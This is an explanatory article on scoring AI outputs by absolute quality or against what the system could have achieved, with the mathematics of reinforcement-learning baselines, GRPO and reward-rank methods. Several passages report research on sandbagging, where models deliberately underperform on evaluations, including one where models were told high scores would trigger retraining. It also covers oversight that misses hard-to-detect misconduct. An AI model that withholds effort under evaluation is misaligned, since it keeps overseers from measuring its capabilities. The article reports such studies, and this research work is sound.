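# Scoring AI outputs by absolute quality or against what the system could have achieved

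## The two scores and the decisions they serve

People who build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems need a way to score outputs such as essays, proofs, programs and medical summaries. The rater may be a person, another AI model, or both working together. Most scores measure how good the output is. A less familiar kind measures how close the output comes to the best the same system could have produced on the same task. The two scores can differ. A mediocre answer to a very hard question may be the best the system can do, while a decent answer to an easy question may fall well short of its best.

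Developers use scores to train a system by rewarding high-scoring outputs. After training, they and their customers also use scores to decide whether to rely on an output or on the system that produced it. A score that suits one of these purposes can mislead when used for another.

### Definitions and a worked example

Write x for a task and y for an output. For a language model, a program that generates text, the task is usually a written prompt. The absolute score U(x, y) rates how good y is as a response to x, whoever or whatever produced it. Here it runs from 0 to 1. The capability estimate b(x) is an estimate of the quality the system could have reached on x. It depends on the task and on the system, but not on the particular output under review. The capability-relative score is the difference between them:

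U(x, y) − b(x)

When the difference is negative, its size is the shortfall. Take one output on an easy task and another, from the same system, on a hard one:

| Task | Absolute score | Capability estimate | Capability-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |

The easy-task output has a much higher absolute score, 0.80 against 0.40. The hard-task output has the higher capability-relative score, because the system came within 0.02 of its limit on that task but fell 0.15 short on the easy one. Both rankings are valid, since someone who has to act on an answer needs the absolute score, while someone who suspects the system of underperforming needs the last column.

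This kind of reversal can only happen between outputs for different tasks. For two outputs from the same prompt, the same b(x) is subtracted from both absolute scores, so their ranking doesn't change. The capability-relative score also has an additional source of error, which is the rater's estimate of the system's limit. If the rater puts that limit at 0.80 instead of 0.95 on the easy task, the shortfall disappears even though the output is the same.

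A shortfall such as the −0.15 in the table does not show what caused it. The system may have misread the required format, drawn an unlucky sample, or underperformed on purpose. Only the last is withheld effort, which the research literature calls sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines a sandbagging model as one that has a capability but deliberately performs below it under evaluation, and distinguishes this from ordinary failure and from refusals on safety grounds.

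### What "could have achieved" may mean

Evaluators have to define b(x) before they can estimate it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, argues that evaluators routinely treat test scores as measurements of capability without defining "capability". The phrase "could have achieved" is similarly unclear, with at least four possible meanings.

The most modest standard is the model's average output. Language models sample text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields better answers on some runs than on others, and the average is the natural forecast for one more run. Against this standard, a typical output scores about zero and a good one scores above zero. If the model averages 0.70 on the easy task, the output at 0.80 scores +0.10, compared with −0.15 in the table.

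The best of many samples sets a higher bar. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a hand-made example of ten tasks, with four attempts at each, to show how far the average and the best can differ. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts but no task on all four. Both can have a 60% pass rate, since 24 successes in 40 attempts fit either pattern. But the first model solves 60% of the tasks at least once, and the second solves 90%. The second model's average is therefore 30 percentage points below its own best of four, while the first model has no shortfall.

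The best of many samples also depends on how many samples one draws, and a large enough number will include lucky guesses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as feasible only if the model's probability of success clears a set margin. Proving that a task is out of reach is harder. If a model fails all 128 attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is still about 0.023, so a model that succeeds once in fifty tries on average could produce the same result.

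What the system could have achieved can also mean the best it does after elicitation, which is prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or other work meant to bring out its full performance. This is close to a philosophical account, reported in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Elicitation is the practical substitute for trying, and the results depend heavily on the method. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), prompting worked unreliably on models that were deliberately underperforming, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored their full performance.

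The most demanding reading of "what the system could have achieved" is the best output that the model's knowledge would allow, even if no amount of sampling produces it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three small open models with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. The researchers drew 1,000 answers per question from each model and trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand. For 9% of the questions, the classifier then ranked that answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

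On those questions the best of 1,000 samples scores zero, while the standard set by the model's knowledge is a perfect answer. The result depends on a classifier that the researchers trained on about 2,000 other questions, so it may partly reflect what the classifier learned. The average relative gap between what a model encoded and what it expressed was also 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. A knowledge-based estimate is probably best read as an upper limit, which may be beyond the reach of any known way of running the model.

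Only some of these readings have a fixed order. The best of several samples is never below their average, but a single attempt after elicitation may well be worse than the best of 1,000 ordinary ones. A capability-relative score therefore means little unless its author says which reading it uses and how many samples or how much elicitation went into it.

### Comparisons with other outputs and other systems

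Choosing the better of two outputs compares them with each other, not with what the system could have done. It is also the usual way to gather human judgements for training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, distinguishes rankings, which put outputs in order and are commonly used for training, from ratings, which give each output its own score. Lambert notes that the answer a rater chooses is often not correct in any global sense. It only has to be better than the alternatives shown, which may all be wrong. If the easy-task output, at 0.80, is compared with another at 0.60, it wins despite being 0.15 below what the system could have reached, and the win alone reveals neither its score nor that shortfall.

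Comparing a system with people or with a rival system also changes the standard it is judged by. If a human expert would score 0.90 on the hard task, the system's output is 0.50 below the expert and 0.02 below the system's own limit. The larger gap matters to an employer deciding who should do the work, but it is not evidence that the system held anything back.

Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because the wording confused her, and a model may fail for a similarly superficial reason, such as the answer format. Human participants may also get instructions and practice trials that the model does not. A gap between human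 and model scores can therefore reflect differences in test conditions as well as in ability. A badly run test can likewise make an estimate of the system's own capability too low.

### How reinforcement learning uses a score

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by producing outputs and receiving a number for each. Nobody has to show it a correct answer. The model counts as a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible outputs y for each prompt x. Training repeats a short loop:

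1. The training program takes a prompt x from a dataset.
2. The model samples an output y from its policy.
3. A rater, or an automatic checker, assigns a reward r(x, y).
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the many internal numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise the reward it can expect.

Lambert explains that an episode for a language model usually consists of one prompt and one complete output, and that the reward applies to the entire output.

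The quantity that training tries to increase is the expected reward J, the average of r(x, y) over prompts from the dataset and outputs from the policy. Writing θ for the parameters and α for the size of the step, the update is

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

where the gradient ∇J(θ) points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. No computer can average over every possible text, so the program estimates the gradient from the outputs it has sampled, using the identity

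∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the output y more probable, and the reward scales the update in that direction. Other things equal, a reward of 0.80 produces an update twice as large as a reward of 0.40. An output that the model never samples gets no update of its own, however good it would have been.

In practice, developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward before the update. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) writes the result, called the advantage, as R(x, y) − b(x), where the baseline b(x) does not depend on the output. The capability-relative score has exactly the same form but a different purpose. A baseline is meant to reduce noise in the gradient estimate, and the simplest ones that Lambert describes are averages of rewards. A capability estimate is a factual claim about the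 system, and it can be false. Whether a false estimate would harm training depends on the algebra of the update.

### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of early work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. In March 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer trains a system, A, by rewarding its outputs, and Christiano wanted A to learn a policy that maximizes quality to the best of A's ability. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online encyclopedia entry last edited that month, describes the goal in nearly the same terms, as giving A an incentive to make "its best effort".

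Both statements tie the target to what A can do, but the Arbital entry does not make the reward capability-relative. It has the overseer, B, reward each output with an absolute score, B's estimate of the output's quality. It then argues that if this estimate is efficient relative to A, roughly meaning that A cannot predict where it errs, then by A's own estimate A does best by maximizing true quality. The argument does not use an estimate of A's limits. A looks for the highest-scoring output it can find, and its limits determine where it stops.

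*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) raises the concern that an overseer might not be able to judge quality at all. It credits Christiano with the point that being cleverer than the system is not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, if a program that writes novels plagiarizes one, a more intelligent human reader may fail to notice. The same concern appears in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets as its goal an oversight signal as good as one from a human who understood all of the system's reasons for an output. This goal places the same demand on the rater's knowledge whichever score the rater computes.

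### Three decisions

The choice between the scores matters at three points. The first is when a developer decides what to reward. The reversal in the table may matter less here than it seems, since training adjusts the probabilities of outputs separately for each prompt and never involves choosing between an answer to an easy task and an answer to a hard one.

A user has to decide whether to act on a particular output. Suppose a clinic will rely on a summary only if its quality is at least 0.70. The easy-task output passes and the hard-task output fails. The system came within 0.02 of its limit on the hard task, but that makes no difference to the patient.

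The remaining decision is how far to trust the system itself, and here the shortfall can matter more than the quality. When a developer tests whether a model could help with something dangerous, a low score is reassuring only if the model could not have scored higher. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because the tester has to measure it against a capability that may be unknown. In one of its experiments, the researchers told models that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to retraining that removed the capability. They tested each model only on questions it had already answered correctly under plain conditions, so any wrong answer was a shortfall against something the model had already done. But a model that gets a question right only some of the time will miss a few on the second attempt by chance, so a drop suggests sandbagging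 only if it is larger than chance would produce.

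## Choosing a training reward: when the two scores teach the same thing

In the standard form of reinforcement learning, training on capability-relative scores gives the same average update as training on absolute scores. The capability estimate drops out of that average, even when the estimate is wrong. The choice of score matters when the training program rescales the scores, trains the model on outputs that another model produced, or picks training examples from a pool that mixes different tasks.

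### Why the capability estimate drops out

The training program moves the parameters by the average of r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own outputs. If the reward is U(x, y) − b(x), that average splits into a part with U(x, y), which is the update under absolute scores, and a part with b(x). For every prompt, the part with b(x) is zero:

1. Write it as a sum over all possible outputs: Σ π(y | x) b(x) ∇ log π(y | x).
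2. The estimate b(x) has the same value for every output, so it can move outside the sum.
3. By the rules of calculus, ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. The two factors of π cancel, leaving b(x) Σ ∇π(y | x).
4. A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum. The probabilities always add up to 1, and a constant has a gradient of zero, so the result is b(x) · ∇1 = 0.

A model can make one output more probable only by making others less probable, so adding the same amount to every output's reward favours none of them.

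Suppose the model can give only two answers to the easy task from the earlier table: A, with an absolute score of 0.80, and B, with 0.60. It currently picks A a quarter of the time. A single parameter θ sets the probability of A, π(A) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so a positive update to θ makes A more likely. At the current θ, ∇ log π is 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B.

| b(x) | Update after sampling A | Update after sampling B | Average update | Standard deviation |
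|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absolute score) | +0.600 | −0.150 | +0.0375 | 0.325 |
| 0.95 (true limit) | −0.1125 | +0.0875 | +0.0375 | 0.087 |
| 0.80 (false limit) | 0 | +0.050 | +0.0375 | 0.022 |
| 0.65 (average score) | +0.1125 | +0.0125 | +0.0375 | 0.043 |

The average is the same in every row. When b(x) is 0.95, sampling A makes A less likely, because its reward is −0.15. But B is sampled three times as often and has a larger penalty, −0.35, and each penalty on B makes A more likely.

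Only the noise differs, and it is lower with the false limit than with the true one. In this example, the noise's standard deviation is proportional to the distance between b(x) and 0.75, so a baseline of 0.75 would remove the noise. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the prompt's expected reward, here 0.65, as the baseline that minimizes noise. That is a good rule of thumb but is exact only when high-scoring and low-scoring outputs have equally large gradients.

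The proof applies to each prompt separately, so each prompt has the same influence on training as it would under absolute scores. This is true even when an easy task has a large shortfall and a hard task has a small one.

### What the proof assumes

The rater has to set b(x) without looking at the output. If a rater instead infers the system's limit from the answer, putting it at 0.95 after reading A and at 0.60 after reading B, the rewards become −0.15 and 0, and the average update becomes −0.028. Training now favours the worse answer, because a good answer raises the standard the rater applies to it. The program must also treat b(x) as a fixed number while computing the update, even if the target rises with the model's past performance.

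For the two scores to teach the same thing, the outputs must come from the model in training, but in practice they often come from a slightly older version. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a mismatch between generation and training as inevitable in practical systems, where the parameters may have changed by the time the program learns from an output. Suppose the samples came from an older version that picked A half the time. The average update is then +0.225 with absolute scores, which makes A more likely, and −0.0125 with b(x) at 0.95, which makes A less likely.

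One remedy is to multiply each update by the ratio of the current model's probability for that output to the older model's. In the example, this restores the average of +0.0375 under either score. But the ratio is a product of one factor per token (a word or part of a word), and its variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proved that, without this correction, a broad class of updates can leave the best policy unchanged only if they include a penalty for drifting from a reference model and the baseline equals the best policy's expected reward after that penalty. A capability estimate will usually differ from that value.

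With older samples and no correction, a lower baseline pulls the model towards the outputs in the data, and a higher one pushes it away from them. Cao and colleagues show that the pull can be useful because it makes the model cautious about outputs that the data barely cover. The push is more dangerous. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that negative rewards on another policy's outputs drive the model away from them without limit, which eventually causes degenerate behaviour. If b(x) is the best the system could have done, almost every capability-relative score is zero or negative, which is harmless with fresh samples but risky with old ones.

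### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training models to reason, takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of G outputs with scores R₁ to R_G, and computes their average μ and standard deviation σ. A variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", omits the division by σ. The advantage of output i, the number that scales its update, is:

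GRPO: (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Dr. GRPO: Rᵢ − μ

Subtracting b(x) from every score lowers μ by the same amount and leaves σ unchanged, so either method gives each output exactly the same advantage whether the scores are absolute or capability-relative. The group average includes the output's own score, so it isn't strictly independent of that output. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only multiplies each advantage by (G − 1)/G, compared with subtracting the average score of the other outputs. For a group of eight the factor is 7/8, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate.

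GRPO's division by σ has a larger effect, because it gives rare successes a good deal of extra weight. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. If one output in eight is correct, μ is 0.125 and σ is 0.331, so the correct output gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65. If four of the eight are correct, σ is 0.5 and each correct output gets an advantage of 1. Under Dr. GRPO, the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5.

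That extra weight changes what training maximizes. Let p be the model's chance of success on a prompt. Dr. GRPO raises the average of p over all prompts. In GRPO with large groups, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), so the average update approaches ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p, whose derivative with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so GRPO raises the average of 2·arcsin√p. Going from 5% to 10% success increases 2·arcsin√p by 0.19, while going from 50% to 55% increases it by 0.10.

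This large-group result had already appeared in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025). In July 2026, Bay and Yearick added an exact formula for groups of any size. For right-or-wrong scores, the GRPO update on a prompt is σ times the difference between the average ∇ log π of its correct outputs and that of its wrong ones, and the Dr. GRPO update is σ² times the same difference.

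### Hard prompts or middling ones?

This seems to conflict with several papers in which prompts of medium difficulty dominate training. *Learning on the Job* (2025) uses the size of the GRPO gradient to argue that developers should choose questions the model gets right half the time. *Prompt replay* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for Dr. GRPO, and *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) lists several methods that focus training on such prompts.

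Both claims are true, because they concern different quantities. The arcsine result is about the value of each percentage point of improvement, while the papers on middling prompts are about the size of the whole update. That size also depends on how far p moves when the parameters change, which is not very far when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. For a prompt with a single parameter, like the two-answer example, p moves in proportion to p(1 − p):

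| Success rate p | How far p moves: p(1 − p), also the Dr. GRPO update | Weight GRPO puts on each unit of improvement | GRPO update: √(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 4.6 | 0.22 |

The prompt with a middling success rate gets the largest update under both methods. The prompt with a 5% success rate gets an update 44% as large under GRPO, but only 19% as large under Dr. GRPO. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) derive the same two scaling rules in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* and trace the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

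Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters on real problems using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by a Llama model. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. At a success rate of 5%, only about a third of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, by the formula in *ThinkPrior* (2026), and the rest contribute nothing to the update. When a group contains only one success, that output is the update's only example of a right answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* shows why this makes the update noisy.

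In the simulated run, hard prompts improved faster under GRPO, which brought the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But each of the 6,000 prompts had its own single parameter, so training on one could not affect the others, unlike in a language model. Some of GRPO's lead may come from larger steps, since dividing by σ, which is never above 0.5, at least doubles the size of every step.

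Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to plain p. Under all of them, a sufficiently flexible model does best by answering every question correctly. On their account, fine-tuning a model only on its own correct answers approximately maximizes log p, where a one-percentage-point improvement at 5% counts ten times as much as one at 50%. The choice of scale affects which prompts improve first, and possibly which ones improve at all if training stops early or the model can't master everything.

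Expressing quality as a percentage of capability, U(x, y)/b(x), makes the same kind of change. In plain policy-gradient training, the hard task with a limit of 0.42 would count 2.3 times as much as the easy task with a limit of 0.95, and an error in either estimated limit would change that ratio. GRPO would cancel the factor, because dividing by b(x) scales the scores and their spread equally.

The average and the spread can come from outputs outside the group being scored. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sorted users into clusters with similar tastes and compared each output with all past rewards for that cluster. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly predicted which of four films a user would watch next 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% after ordinary GRPO training. By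 the proof above, the different average can only have helped by reducing noise. Dividing by a different spread may also have helped, because it changes how much each prompt counts.

### Bias in small groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a distortion caused by the small groups usually used in training. If every output in a group succeeds, or every output fails, all the advantages are zero. So only mixed groups contribute to training, and their averages misstate the model's true success rate.

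For a prompt with a 5% success rate and groups of eight, a mixed group's average is at least 0.125, because the group contains at least one success. Over all mixed groups, the average is about 0.149, roughly three times the true rate. Without the division by σ, the advantages in those groups are therefore too low by about 0.10 on average. On easy prompts they are too high, and at a success rate of one half there is no error. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They also show that dividing by σ doesn't remove the problem.

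The theorem doesn't imply that group-based training heads in the wrong direction, although the paper's title suggests it does. Yang and colleagues note that the group average is unbiased over all groups, mixed or not. The zeros from the uniform groups exactly balance the distortion in the mixed ones, so the average Dr. GRPO update still points towards a higher success rate. Their proposed correction, which adjusts each prompt's weight according to its difficulty and the model's recent record, improved GRPO and related methods on five mathematics benchmarks. Those gains may show that extra weight on hard prompts is useful, rather than that the uncorrected update was wrong.

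The bias is a more direct problem for anyone who estimates capability from training logs. Some programs discard uniform groups, and in the groups that remain, a model that solves a prompt 5% of the time would appear to solve it 15% of the time.

### Replacing scores with ranks

Another approach scores each output by its rank among outputs that a reference model produces for the same prompt. The reference model is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the rank as

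C(x, y) = the share of reference outputs that score below y, counting ties as half

Subtracting b(x) from every score doesn't change the order of the outputs, so absolute and capability-relative scores give the same ranks. But ranks discard the size of the differences. Suppose the reference outputs score between 0.90 and 0.94 on one task and between 0.05 and 0.40 on another. An output that scores 0.95 on the first task and one that scores 0.42 on the second both get the top rank of 1. Moving from the bottom rank to the top raises the reward by the same amount on both tasks, although it improves quality far more on the second.

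InfAlign then transforms the rank, C, to suit how people will use the model. If users draw four outputs and keep the best, the reward is e^(10C), which rises more between ranks 0.9 and 1.0 than between 0.5 and 0.9. If an attacker draws four outputs and needs only one harmful one, the reward is −e^(−10C), which concentrates the penalty on the worst outputs. InfAlign estimates each rank from 100 reference outputs per prompt. Its error bound implies that, with 95% probability, no rank for a given prompt is off by more than about 0.14.

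InfAlign measures success by how often the trained model's output beats the original model's. When keeping the best of four outputs, InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best earlier method's for helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher for summaries. For harmlessness, judged by the worst of four, the gain was up to 5%. The judge was a larger AI model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so people may not notice the gains, especially the smaller ones.

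Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) uses ranks to solve a mathematical problem. When training includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model, the best policy has an exact formula. It multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) directly would require a sum over every possible text. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace the reward with the share of reference outputs that score no higher than y. If ties are rare, the reference model's own ranks fall evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, and therefore

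Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

Each output now has a known target probability, and the program can train the model to match it, even on stored data. With β at 0.1, a top-ranked output should become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, and a middle-ranked one about a fifteenth as probable.

On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat quality, a Llama model trained with QRPO won 50.6% of comparisons after training on one dataset and 49.8% after another, adjusted for answer length. The best of three rival methods, all of which learn from pairs of outputs, won 49.2% and 47.0%. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases and the best rival passed 30.2%. With a Mistral model, QRPO was barely ahead on one chat dataset and tied on the other, and without the length adjustment it trailed on both. On the first dataset, QRPO used a single reference output per prompt, so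 an output's "rank" recorded only whether it scored at least as high as that reference. These results are therefore weak evidence about the value of precise ranks.

### Selecting outputs across different prompts

Developers also use scores to filter training data, such as by keeping the best 30% of a large pool of outputs and fine-tuning a model on them. Here the choice of score directly affects which outputs the model is trained on. If only one of the two outputs in the previous section's table can be kept, filtering by absolute scores keeps the easy-task output, while filtering by capability-relative scores keeps the hard-task one.

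Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this effect with six reward models (models trained to predict human ratings). For each prompt, they generated up to twelve reference answers with two small language models, then subtracted the average score of those answers from each candidate's score to get a centred score. They selected the top 30% of candidates once by raw score and once by centred score, and compared the quality of the two sets on independent measures.

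| Dataset | Candidates | Quality measure | Effect of centring on the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 378 prompts, 4 answers each | Human helpfulness rating, 0 to 4 | Down 0.07 to 0.33 |
| RoSE | 500 news articles, 8 summaries each | Share of key content included, 0 to 1 | Down by up to 0.052 for five models, up 0.003 for one |
| IFEval | 541 prompts, 6 answers each | Share that follow all instructions | Down 0.059 to 0.107 |

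On HelpSteer, selecting answers by raw score gave an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would have given 3.73, so the largest loss from centring, 0.33, removes most of the benefit of using a reward model. In that case, centring swapped half of the kept answers, rated 3.31 on average, for answers rated 2.65 on average. With two commercial models as judges, the losses were 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

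Centring does harm here because some prompts really do get better answers than others. About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings lies between prompts, and subtracting each prompt's average removes the part of the score that reflects that variation. Centring doesn't change the order of answers within each prompt, so a test that only compares answers to the same prompt can't detect the loss. In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models of two sizes, with and without information about each prompt's average rating. Without that information, the larger model ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected were rated 0.12 lower.

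The size of the loss depended on which models wrote the reference answers. Using six references from a Qwen model, instead of the full twelve from Qwen and Llama, lowered the kept set's rating by a further 0.03 to 0.09. Using six from Llama changed it by between −0.035 and +0.044, and six from a Phi model produced a smaller loss than six from either Qwen or Llama. When a developer centres scores, the choice of reference model therefore partly determines which data are kept.

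These references came from small models that had not written the candidates, so the centred scores measured quality relative to those models, not how far each candidate fell short of what its own model could have achieved. The test also defined success as absolute quality, which favours absolute scores. Someone looking for tasks on which a system underperformed would want a different selection. Preliminary fine-tuning on the two kinds of selected data showed no difference in results, so it remains unproven that selecting by centred scores makes a finished model worse.

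The table below shows, for each training set-up, whether switching between absolute and capability-relative scores changes the result, assuming the rater fixes b(x) before seeing the output.

| Training set-up | Does the choice of score matter? |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the model's own fresh outputs | Not on average; only the noise changes |
| GRPO or Dr. GRPO | No; the group average cancels b(x) exactly |
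| Rank among a reference model's outputs | No; the ranks are identical |
| Choosing the best of several outputs for one prompt | No; the order is identical |
| Quality as a percentage of capability, plain policy gradient | Yes; tasks with low estimates count for more |
| Outputs from an older or different model, without correction | Yes; the update can even reverse direction |
| Keeping the top share of a pool that spans many prompts | Yes; different outputs survive |

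## Checking that the model explores enough for absolute rewards

Absolute and capability-relative rewards have the same average effect on training. Both can reinforce only the best of the outputs that the model samples, so a better output that it never samples can't be rewarded. The 2016 argument for informed oversight assumed that a system rewarded for quality would look for the best output it could find. A language model in training samples its outputs at random from its current policy instead of searching for the best one.

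### A better answer that the model almost never tries

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, with absolute scores of 0.6 and 0.9. Let p be the probability of the better answer, and let z be the logit difference, the number that the model converts into a probability through p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The expected reward is

J = 0.6(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.6 + 0.3p

Since p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient is

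dJ/dz = 0.3 · p(1 − p)

| Probability of the better answer | Gradient | Average steps until it first appears, at 16 samples a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 63 |
| One in a million | 0.0000003 | 62,500 |

The better answer has the same reward in every row, but the gradient in the last row is 250,000 times smaller than in the first, and training may well end before the model samples that answer. Until then, every sample scores 0.6, so the model learns nothing from this prompt under GRPO.

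Sampling the better answer once doesn't help much either. In a group of 16 with one better answer, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about 3.9. With a step size of 1, the update raises its probability from one in a million to about 1.3 in a million. Even if the program could compute the exact gradient, it would need about 3.3 million steps of that size to raise the probability from one in a million to 50%. Starting from 10%, it would need about 44 steps.

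A capability-relative reward doesn't fix this. If the rater correctly puts the system's limit at 0.9, the usual answer earns −0.3 instead of 0.6, which reveals the shortfall. But the average update is still 0.3 · p(1 − p), by the baseline proof. Penalizing an answer moves probability from it to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, so a one-in-a-million answer gains almost nothing.

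### When every sample scores about the same

Real models choose among vastly more than two outputs, but a similar result holds. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt x

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x) · STD[r(x, y)]^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward on the prompt, so the left side is the size of the gradient that the prompt contributes. L is the length of the output in tokens. γ(x) measures how much the model's raw next-token scores can change when its parameters change slightly. STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs for that prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1. If STD falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper bound on the gradient's size falls by a factor of 100.

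The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a model whose outputs all score 0.2 gets no stronger a training signal than one whose outputs all score 0.9. Subtracting a capability estimate can't help either, because it leaves the spread of rewards unchanged.

The true gradient may be far below the theorem's ceiling. In the two-answer example, when one answer has a one-in-a-million probability, the spread is 0.0003 and the ceiling is about 0.027 (taking γ as 1), but the gradient is only 0.0000003. A tiny spread therefore guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient may still be too small to be useful when the spread is moderate.

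The 2023 paper extends the result to PPO, another common training method. Dividing by the spread, as GRPO does, doesn't solve the problem either, because Bay and Yearick's formula for GRPO's update still has the spread as a factor. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a matching bound for right-or-wrong rewards, in which the largest possible gradient is proportional to the group's standard deviation.

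To find out how often this happens, Razin and colleagues used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly every output earned the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards for those prompts least. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on correct answers. On ToTTo, where the model describes a table in one sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On a film-review dataset, where few prompts combined low reward with low spread, the correlation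 was 0.72 under both methods.

These correlations could be due to bad luck in sampling alone. The researchers tested this with small image and text classifiers, which have few enough labels to compute the exact gradient over all of them. They first trained each classifier to favour several labels per example, then rewarded only one correct label. For some examples, that label was not among the favoured ones. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even though the gradient included every label, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. So sampling is only part of the problem, since a very unlikely output barely affects the gradient even when it is included.

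On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate, sampling at a higher temperature (which flattens the model's probabilities) and adding a bonus for varied outputs all gave lower rewards, at most 0.080. Training on demonstrations first gave 0.537. The space of possible texts is so large that extra randomness mostly produces different bad outputs.

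### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

A reward can rank every output correctly and still produce almost no spread. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, followed up the earlier theorem with a lower limit on training time. Under idealized training with very small steps, the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

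(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the square of the spread, averaged over the training prompts and measured on the model before training starts. This holds for true quality as well as for the reward used in training, and it holds however accurate the reward is.

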